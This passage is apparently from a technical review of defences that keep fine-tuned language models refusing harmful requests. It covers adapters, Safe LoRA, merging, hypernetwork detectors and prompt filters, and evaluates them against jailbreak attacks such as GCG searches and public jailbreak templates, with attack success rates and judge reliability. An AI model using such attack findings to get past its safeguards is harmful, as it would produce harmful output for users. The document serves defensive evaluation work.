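An ASR of 28% on undisguised requests is high for a defended model, but this may be partly due to the judge. Before any task training, the judge classified as harmful 40.7% of Llama's answers to BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) used the same judge on prompts from the same collection and got 4.0% for instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B.

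Wang and colleagues also had a different language model judge 2,400 answers from each version of Qwen2.5-7B. It classified 56 (2.3%) as harmful before task training, 80 (3.3%) after it and 11 (0.5%) with SafeGene. The module reduced harmful answers after task training by both this measure and the main one, but the size of the effect is less clear. Qwen ended up much safer than the original model by this measure, whereas it was only about as safe as the original by the main one.

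All the tests used single requests from fixed lists. Wang and colleagues list multi-turn jailbreaks, other languages and specialised uses as open questions. They also warn that users should check for over-refusal.

### How much does the adjustment add?

To isolate the effect of the last step, Wang and colleagues also attached the module to Qwen2.5-7B with every coefficient fixed at 1. This is nearly a direct test of whether adapting a general defence to a task improves it. The attack success rates are for BeaverTails only.

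| Task | ASR without module (%) | Unadjusted module (%) | Adjusted module (%) | Task accuracy, unadjusted → adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 50.61 | 35.26 | 34.28 | 90.36 → 90.91 |
| Sentiment | 56.43 | 36.35 | 34.85 | 95.64 → 96.56 |
| Sentence pairs | 43.39 | 36.47 | 35.03 | 88.55 → 88.61 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 47.89 | 35.72 | 34.16 | 87.22 → 87.86 |

The adjustment lowered the ASR by 0.98 to 1.56 points. SafeGene reduced the ASR by 15.0 points on average, and the unadjusted module accounted for 13.6 of those points, or about 91%. With 1,733 test prompts, a rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so no single result is convincing. But the ASR and the accuracy improved on all four tasks, which suggests a real but small effect. The largest accuracy gain, on sentiment, was only eight more correct sentences out of 872.

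Adapting a defence to a task may still be worthwhile. The penalty holds the coefficients near 1, and the harmful prompts used for the adjustment come from the same safety data as the module's original training. The test also uses general questions, so it can't detect an improvement on harmful requests that take the form of the task. Jan and colleagues got much larger gains by matching the safety data to the format of the requests. The insurer would probably gain more from putting harmful letters into the 64 examples than from tuning the strengths on general examples.

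Two further comparisons would help. Fitting a single strength for the whole module would show whether separate coefficients are worth having. Training the entire adapter on the same 128 examples would show whether 20 numbers are too few.

### Removing the harmful part of the task adapter

The insurer could also leave out the defensive adapter (b = 0) and correct the task adapter. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed an early way to do this that needs no training or safety data. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the base model, before chat and safety training, from those of the aligned chat model:

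V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

They treat V as a record of what the model learned about safety and use it to build a matrix

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They then compare the task update ΔW with CΔW. If the cosine between the two is below a threshold, they replace ΔW with CΔW in that layer. Otherwise they leave the layer alone.

C multiplies each output direction by σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is V's strength (its singular value) in that direction. Hsu and colleagues call this a projection, but a true projection keeps some directions at full size and removes the rest. Suppose V has 4,096 directions, all with a strength of 0.5. Then ‖V‖_F = √(4096 × 0.25) = 32, and the factor is 0.25/32, or about 0.008. With weights like these, Safe LoRA would shrink the task update to less than 1% of its size in any layer flagged as suspicious, effectively switching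 the task adapter off there.

One of their results fits this reading. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 3.03% to 95.76%. Correcting every layer then returned the ASR to exactly 3.03% and gave a conversation score of 6.34, close to the original model's 6.31.

Correcting a few layers can preserve most of the task skill. After Llama-2 learned to summarise dialogues from harmless examples, its ASR was 9.70%. Correcting about 11% of the layers lowered the ASR to 3.94%, while the summary score rose from 49.57% to 50.96%. This is a good result in a case close to the insurer's. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, harmless training had barely changed the ASR. The correction lowered it only from 7.27% to 6.97%, and summary quality fell by 1.4 points.

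Other groups have had mixed results with Safe LoRA. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that it protected Gemma but not Llama when 5% of the training examples were unsafe. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports poor results with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, and concludes that Safe LoRA needs an aligned model that is strong enough. After a switch to Zephyr-7B, the paper reports that its own method was safer than Safe LoRA. But Zephyr had no explicit safety training, so this comparison may understate how well Safe LoRA can work.

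### A softer correction

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues designed CSULoRA to weaken suspicious parts of an update without discarding them. They also start from V, but find both its main input directions and its main output directions, keeping enough of each to cover 95% of V's energy. They then split the task update into four parts: one within both sets of directions, one within the output set only, one within the input set only, and one outside both.

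The first part stays unchanged. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref), with E_ref = E_aligned + 0.05E_total

where E is the energy of the part in question, E_aligned is the energy of the unchanged part and E_total is the energy of the whole update. This formula is the exact solution to a problem that balances two aims: staying close to the original update and reducing the energy outside the safety directions.

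If the unchanged part has 40% of the energy and the other three have 20% each, E_ref is 45% and γ for those three is 1/(1 + 20/45), or 0.69, so the correction is mild. If the unchanged part has only 5%, the two mixed parts 10% each and the outside part 75%, E_ref is 10%. The mixed parts then shrink to half their size and the outside part to 12%. No part can shrink below 1/21 of its original size, or about 5%, because E is never more than 20 times E_ref. The method then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank, which loses a little more of the update.

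CSULoRA protected both test models well, but its effect on task performance differed. Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.6% on following detailed instructions before fine-tuning, 83.0% after it and 79.2% after the correction, so it kept about 60% of its gain. Gemma-3-4B scored 76.5%, 84.4% and 85.8% at the same three stages, so the correction did not lower its score.

The choice of task may have helped. V contains everything the model learned between its base and chat versions, including how to follow instructions, so the directions that CSULoRA protects probably help with this task too. Summarising insurance letters might depend more on directions outside V. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say that V may mix safety with other learning, and Ponkshe and colleagues' results on safety subspaces suggest the same.

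### Averaging with the original model

An even simpler correction averages the model from before task training with the model from after it. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use

W = (1 − λ)W_before + λW_after

With LoRA, this equals W_before + λΔW_task, which scales down the task adapter. It works if the adapter overshoots, as in the one-weight example, or if refusals recover faster than task skill declines.

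Farn and colleagues tested averaging on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, using harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, coding and software tool use, with three random seeds per experiment. Averaging often brought the ASR close to that of the original model while task performance stayed the same or improved. It also restored much of Llama's ability to follow instructions, which task training had reduced. They tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, because they were studying forgetting rather than resistance to attack.

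Averaging can restore only what the starting model had. If the insurer wants averaging to preserve an added defence, it should merge the defensive adapter into the weights before training on letters, so that both models in the average start from the defended weights. If the insurer adds the defence later, averaging can at most restore some of the developer's original refusals.

### Mixing in a safe adapter where the task has drifted

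*SafeMERGE* combines Safe LoRA's cosine test with a general safety adapter. In each layer that fails the test, it replaces the task update with

αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

The safety adapter is an ordinary LoRA that a firm can reuse for every task. With α = 0.7, a merged layer keeps 70% of its task update and adds 30% of the safety update, while the other layers keep the task update unchanged. Ham and colleagues' merge instead removes some of the overlap between the two updates and then combines them in every layer.

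The next table compares three of these methods on models trained with harmless mathematics or medical questions. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers to plain requests, both in per cent. The averaging column uses *SafeMERGE*'s own version of merging with the original chat model.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaging | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
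| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 77.4 / 14.2 | 78.3 / 16.7 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 77.6 / 14.9 | 79.1 / 17.1 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE gave fewer harmful answers than the original models and kept all of the task accuracy. The safety adapter is probably the reason, since neither averaging nor Safe LoRA adds any new safety training. Averaging worked reasonably well on Llama, but Qwen lost half of its gain in mathematics. A different mixing strength might have worked better.

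The choice of layers matters. Selecting them by the size of the change instead of its direction reduced Llama's accuracy in mathematics to 42.1%, far below the original model's. The best cosine threshold ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 across models. The published search for Qwen2-7B's threshold used one of the safety tests from the main comparison, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

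### Comparing the methods on the same models

Wang and colleagues compared SafeGene with Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and SaLoRA, which restricts the task adapter during training. Each cell shows average task accuracy, then average ASR on two sets of plain harmful prompts, both in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 90.8 / 47.5 | 87.4 / 54.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 90.6 / 40.6 | 87.9 / 52.2 |
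| SafeMERGE | 90.8 / 37.8 | 87.2 / 42.0 |
| SaLoRA | 90.9 / 36.8 | 86.5 / 46.4 |
| SafeGene | 91.0 / 33.8 | 87.1 / 32.0 |

(*SafeGene* prints an average of 41.18% for SaLoRA on the smaller model, but its results for the four tasks average 46.4%.)

SafeGene's lead is only three points on the larger model and ten on the smaller one. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same task data and gave those that need safety data the same 3,000 examples. But they ran the comparison themselves and used default settings for the other methods. Their evidence for keeping 70% of the layers also comes from Qwen2.5-7B and BeaverTails, one of the two test sets in this comparison.

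The comparison also leaves out AdvBench, the third set of prompts in the main experiment. On that set, SafeGene lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ASR only from 33.7% to 29.8%, still above the original model's 24.2%.

Tests of SaLoRA show how much results can vary between research groups. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues used SaLoRA to train a three-billion-parameter Llama on data with 5% harmful examples and measured an attack success rate of 84%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured 41% with a Llama of the same size and the same share of unsafe data. The survey's Llama refused 82% of harmful requests before training. After training on harmless data, it refused 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. Given the differences between groups, a three-point lead in one group's table is a poor reason to choose SafeGene over SafeMERGE.

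### Generating a detector for a finished model

All the methods so far change the weights that write the summaries. A separate detector avoids this, but task training may change the activations it relies on. HyperSafe addresses this problem by producing a new detector for each fine-tuned model:

1. Aliev and colleagues fine-tune a base model on 18 different datasets. For each resulting model, they train a small side network that reads the model's activations and gives every prompt a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful).
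2. They compute a fingerprint of each model by running 50 prompts from its task and averaging the activations at every layer. They separate the direction of each average from its size.
3. They train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a fingerprint into a suitable side network.
4. For a new task model, they compute its fingerprint and generate the side network in one pass. This step requires no further training or safety data.

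Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the task model answers the rest as usual. The side network adds 3% to 4% to the model's parameters. Each base model first needs its own hypernetwork, and building one takes far more work than training one defensive adapter.

Aliev and colleagues tested 12 datasets, each time leaving the tested dataset out of the hypernetwork's training. On Llama-3-8B, the average rate of harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts fell from 22.4% to 0.1%, and average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5%. On Qwen2-7B, harmful answers fell from 19.2% to 0.1% and accuracy from 73.0% to 72.8%. For comparison, they continued training each finished Llama model on a single safety example. This lowered the rate of harmful answers to 0.7%, but average accuracy fell to 54.0%.

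The average accuracy obscures a drop in Llama's accuracy on news topics, from 94.1% to 90.6%. The detector can lower accuracy only by refusing prompts that the model would have answered correctly, so it must have refused at least 3.5% of these harmless articles. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse 350 of the insurer's 10,000 letters every month.

Aliev and colleagues also report that HyperSafe does far better than Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter screening model, but the BeaverTails figures they give for the two aren't comparable. HyperSafe's 0.1% is the share of answers that were harmful. Llama Guard's 53.6% must be the share of prompts it failed to flag, because the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of those prompts even without a filter.

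It is unclear how closely the detector has to match the model. A side network generated for a LoRA-trained model also worked on a fully fine-tuned version for the same task, with at most 0.1% harmful answers and almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration prompts from outside the task left safety intact but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, so the fingerprint may do more to prevent false alarms than to catch harmful requests. Comparing HyperSafe with one fixed side network for all the fine-tuned models would show whether the hypernetwork is worth building.

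## Do the reported gains survive stronger tests?

Most methods of combining a defence with task training have an adjustable strength, such as λ in joint training or the mixing weight in a merge. A table with one setting per method can't show which method is better, because the researchers may have chosen a more cautious setting for one of them.

### Comparing trade-offs

A fairer comparison runs each method at several strengths and plots task score against ASR. If one setting beats another on both measures, there is no reason to choose the worse one. Suppose the insurer tries three settings (all figures are invented).

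| Setting | Summaries accepted (%) | ASR (%) | Harmless letters about crimes refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 88 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 87 | 12 | 2 |

If only the first two measures count, the insurer can discard C because B dominates it, and the choice between A and B depends on how much harm a bad answer could do. If over-refusal counts as a third measure, C remains an option. If 1,000 letters a month mention a crime, C wrongly refuses 80 fewer of them than B.

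The same check can be applied to published results. Ham and colleagues compared four ways of merging adapters, and only Task Arithmetic can be ruled out on attack success rate (ASR) and mathematics accuracy. Between any two of the other three, one has the lower ASR and the other has the higher accuracy.

Joining the remaining points for each method gives its trade-off curve. If one method has the lower ASR at every level of task performance, it is the better choice on these two measures. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much task performance the firm is willing to give up. The methods' ranking can also reverse when researchers test with attacks instead of plain harmful requests.

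### SkillSafe-Bench

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, measured how much the two kinds of test differ. Their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, covers chat models that have gained a skill by merging. They took Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and merged each with the weight change from either a mathematics LoRA or a public "uncensored" version that no longer refuses harmful requests. Using four merging methods at five strengths each produced 120 merged models.

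The researchers tested all of these models on 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench. On a smaller selection of the models, they also ran GCG, the automated string search, for 100 steps on each of 50 randomly chosen requests. An answer counted as harmful only if both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 classified it as harmful.

The table shows results on those 50 requests for the mathematics skill. Each cell gives the ASR on plain requests and then under GCG.

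| Strength of mathematics adapter | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 24 → 48 | 20 → 22 | 50 → 50 |
| 0.2 | 24 → 38 | 8 → 6 | 54 → 58 |
| 0.6 | 10 → 28 | 6 → 12 | 64 → 54 |
| 1.0 | 12 → 36 | 4 → 10 | 58 → 56 |

The attack raised the ASR of the Qwen merges from 10–24% to 28–38%, while the Llama merges stayed at or below 12%. At a strength of 0.6, the two models looked about equally safe on plain requests, but the attack worked more than twice as often on Qwen. (Some rates fell under attack. A real attacker could go back to the plain request, so those falls don't mean that the model was safer.)

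Qwen's weakness came from the original model. GCG succeeded on 48% of requests to that model, a higher rate than for any of the three mathematics merges.

The harmless skill didn't always raise the static ASR either. On the full set of 400 requests, it lowered Qwen's from 19.5% to as little as 8.3% and Llama's from 17.0% to as little as 6.0%, but raised Mistral's from 48.3% to as much as 66.5%. Ma and colleagues don't treat the falls as a real improvement, because they found that most of the effect came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

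At a strength of 1.0, this merge reproduces the fine-tuned model, so the last row also shows how one epoch of harmless training affects resistance to attack. GCG's success rate on Llama fell from 22% to 10%. But Zhang and colleagues found that code training made Llama much more vulnerable to GCG. The two studies used different tasks, training lengths and judges, so neither is a good basis for predicting the effect of training on letters.

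SkillSafe-Bench contains no defensive adapters, but its results are a reason for caution about SafeGene and DDPO. Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene only on fixed prompts, and the attacks used to test DDPO don't appear to have targeted the defended model.

### One attack is not enough

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with other attacks. With 500 steps instead of 100, GCG succeeded on 40% of requests to a Qwen mathematics merge and 12% of those to the matching Llama merge. A set of six public jailbreak templates succeeded on 66–76% of requests to the Qwen merges and 22–24% of those to the Llama merges.

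The templates are the same for every model, so this is a static test. A single template succeeded on 74% of requests to a Qwen merge. The insurer could therefore find much of this weakness with little effort by adding known jailbreaks to its fixed list of prompts.

The ranking of models can also depend on the attack. With the mathematics skill at a strength of 0.6, Gemma-2-9B had an ASR of 2% on plain requests, 4% under GCG and 60% with the templates. The rates for Phi-4-mini were 14%, 32% and 14%. A firm would therefore choose Gemma if it tested only with GCG, but Phi if it tested only with the templates. Gemma's weakness to the templates came from the original model, on which they succeeded 64% of the time.

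A defence can seem to work for the same reason. Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with the uncensored model and tried two repairs. SubSafe-Merge compares the original model with a version that has lost its refusals, finds the main directions in which they differ and removes those directions from the merged update. The other repair, based on SafeMERGE but without mixing in a safety adapter, drops the entire update wherever it lies mostly in those directions.

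| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain requests (%) | GCG (%) | Templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.5 | 48 | 76 |
| Merged with uncensored model | 46.0 | 54 | 72 |
| Merged, with SubSafe-Merge | 18.2 | 36 | 76 |
| Merged, with suspicious updates dropped | 16.5 | 24 | 74 |

Both repairs brought the ASR on plain requests back to about its original level. The last model looks twice as robust as the original under GCG, but it shows no improvement against the templates. Ma and colleagues conclude that the repair probably made GCG's short search harder without making the model more robust.

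SubSafe-Merge also did not help in a case closer to the insurer's. Training Qwen on Alpaca's everyday instructions and merging the result at a strength of 0.6 raised its ASR on plain requests from 20% to 28%. With SubSafe-Merge applied, the ASR was 29%, because the damage lay outside the directions that the method removes.

Research on malicious fine-tuning has a similar gap. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that developers typically test their defences against a fixed amount of training.

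### How much could be chance?

The Llama merge with an ASR of 12% gave harmful answers to 6 of 50 requests. A different 50 requests might have given a noticeably different rate. The Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If p is the observed rate and n is the number of requests, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

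where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 6% to 24%. With 60 successes in 500 requests, it would be about 9% to 15%. Even no successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, so a reported ASR of 0% on a small test doesn't mean that attacks never work.

The matching Qwen merge had 14 successes in 50, or 28%, with an interval of 17% to 42%. The two intervals overlap, but this doesn't mean the models are equally safe. Qwen did worse at every strength and under several attacks, which makes the case for a difference stronger than this pair of results alone would make it.

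Both tests used the same requests, so their results can be compared request by request. For the Qwen merge at a strength of 0.6, Ma and colleagues report eight requests that failed in plain form but succeeded under GCG, and none that did the reverse, though the rates in the table imply nine rather than eight. If the attack made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%.

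These calculations account only for variation from the choice of requests, not for differences between training runs, which Fraser and colleagues found can be considerable. They also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

### When judges disagree

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

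Ma and colleagues checked their two-judge rule against their own labels for 100 answers and found 84% agreement. Because two sets of labels will sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's κ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two-judge rule had a κ of 0.66, which implies that chance alone would give about 53% agreement. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.78 by itself and Llama Guard 0.42, so adding the second judge reduced agreement with the human labels. The second judge barely affected the main comparison, since Qwen's merges were still about three times as vulnerable as Llama's when the HarmBench classifier judged alone.

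*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that different judges' verdicts on the same answers correlate only moderately, and recommends reporting results from several judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a study with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were right only slightly more than half the time. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, so agreement between judges does not guarantee that their verdict is correct.

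Those cases were unusually hard because the researchers kept only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) checked both flagged and unflagged answers. The HarmBench classifier agreed with their labels for 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. If a judge flags 30 of 200 answers and only 60% of those are harmful, the ASR falls from 15% to 9%. This correction doesn't count harmful answers that the judge missed. If 5% of the other 170 were harmful, the true rate would be about 13%. Evaluators therefore need to check some unflagged answers too.

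False alarms matter most when an attack gets many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags a random 1% of the model's answers as harmful. With 100 attempts per request, the measured ASR would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on mass sampling had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

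A judge may also make more mistakes with one defence than with another. Circuit breakers, for example, can make a model produce garbled text, which might be harder to classify than a refusal. The human labels in that study don't cover defended models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Filters outside the model

Instead of an adapter, the insurer could use separate models to screen prompts and answers. Training on letters would not change these filters' weights. Luo and Han tested 15 defences of this general type against 19 attacks. Some defences block harmful prompts, some add text such as a safety reminder to the prompt, and others block harmful answers. Each attack had 5 to 80 attempts per request, depending on its category, and counted as successful if one attempt worked.

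Luo and Han recommend three combinations. The table gives the average relative reduction in ASR, the relative change in utility and the added time per answer.

| Filters | Size (billion parameters) | Reduction in ASR (%) | Change in utility (%) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two on prompts | 7.1 | 86.7 | −9.6 | −0.02 |
| Two on prompts, two on answers | 35.1 | 94.6 | −7.8 | +0.48 |
| Two on prompts, safety reminder, three on answers | 43.1 | 97.4 | −9.2 | +2.16 |

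Both larger combinations beat the smallest on attack success rate (ASR) and utility, so the smallest one's advantages are size and speed. However, no model in this comparison has both results. The ASR figures come from two older models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, while the utility figures come from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

The averages also obscure how well some attacks still work. With two prompt filters, the most successful of the five test attacks got through on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, and a sensible attacker would use that one. With the largest combination, no attack succeeded on more than 7% of requests to either model.

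Luo and Han then measured ASR, utility and over-refusal together on two newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the largest combination reduced the ASR by 100%, raised utility by 1.4% and wrongly refused 7.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. It beat the middle combination on all three measures (92.3%, −1.9% and 8.0%). The smallest combination did worst on ASR and utility (90.4% and −6.3%) but refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts, so it could still be the best choice for a firm that receives many innocent letters about crimes.

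Even 1.2% may understate over-refusal in ordinary use. The smallest combination blocks some prompts and doesn't change the answers to the rest, so the fall in utility of 6% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite suggests that it blocked many ordinary instructions.

These results don't show whether filters are better than adapters, because Luo and Han didn't test defences that involve training the model. They also chose attacks for their success on undefended models, which could leave out attacks that are good at getting past filters. The tests covered direct, single-turn requests, but the insurer also has to worry about instructions inside a customer's letter.

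A system with a fixed filter can still become less safe after task training. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and the model answers 10% of the rest, for an overall ASR of 1%. If training on letters raises the model's rate to 40%, the overall ASR rises to 4%, even though the filter still blocks 90% of harmful requests. The filter may also miss harmful requests written in the format of the task, as Llama Guard did with many harmful translation requests.

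The adapter would be cheaper to run, because a LoRA adds very few parameters, while the smallest recommended combination would nearly double the number the insurer has to run. The insurer could also use both a filter and an adapter, but it would have to test them together, since using both would add little protection if they miss the same requests.

### Designing a fair test

The insurer could settle more of these questions by comparing joint training, a frozen defence and a defence added afterwards, all starting from the same base model. Every method would get the same letters, the same number of safety examples and the same number of trial runs for choosing settings. The comparison would also need a version trained on the letters without a defence. The insurer should test each defence at about five values of λ or adapter strength, using one set of examples to choose the settings and another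 for the final results.

The final test would need four kinds of input:

- ordinary letters, to measure the quality of the summaries
- harmless letters about burglaries, assaults and fires, to measure over-refusal
- letters that contain harmful instructions, in layouts that the safety data didn't include
- general harmful requests, both plain and disguised as known jailbreaks

The insurer should attack the defended and undefended models before and after training on letters. It should search for attacks separately on each version, with any defence switched on and the same number of attempts. Reusing attacks found on the original model would test only whether those attacks transfer.

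About 700 requests per model give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 10% and 15%, assuming separate samples. Fewer may be enough if both models face the same requests. But more requests can't replace repeated training, because they only measure one trained model more precisely. Each training setup should therefore be repeated with several random seeds, and the results should include the spread across seeds as well as the average.

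The full design produces 75 models, from three methods at five strengths with five seeds each. Ma and colleagues needed about 3.5 minutes per request for a 100-step GCG search. At that rate, attacking all 75 models with 700 requests each would take roughly 3,000 hours on one graphics processor. The insurer could first test every model with known jailbreaks, discard the dominated settings and run the slower searches on the rest. Screening with plain requests alone would risk keeping a model like Gemma, which looked safest before it was tested with the templates.

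The insurer should also decide, before it sees the results, how large a difference would change its choice. Ma and colleagues had planned to make the gap between plain and attacked requests their main finding if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap was large for some models and close to zero for others, so they disclosed the original plan and reported the variation instead.
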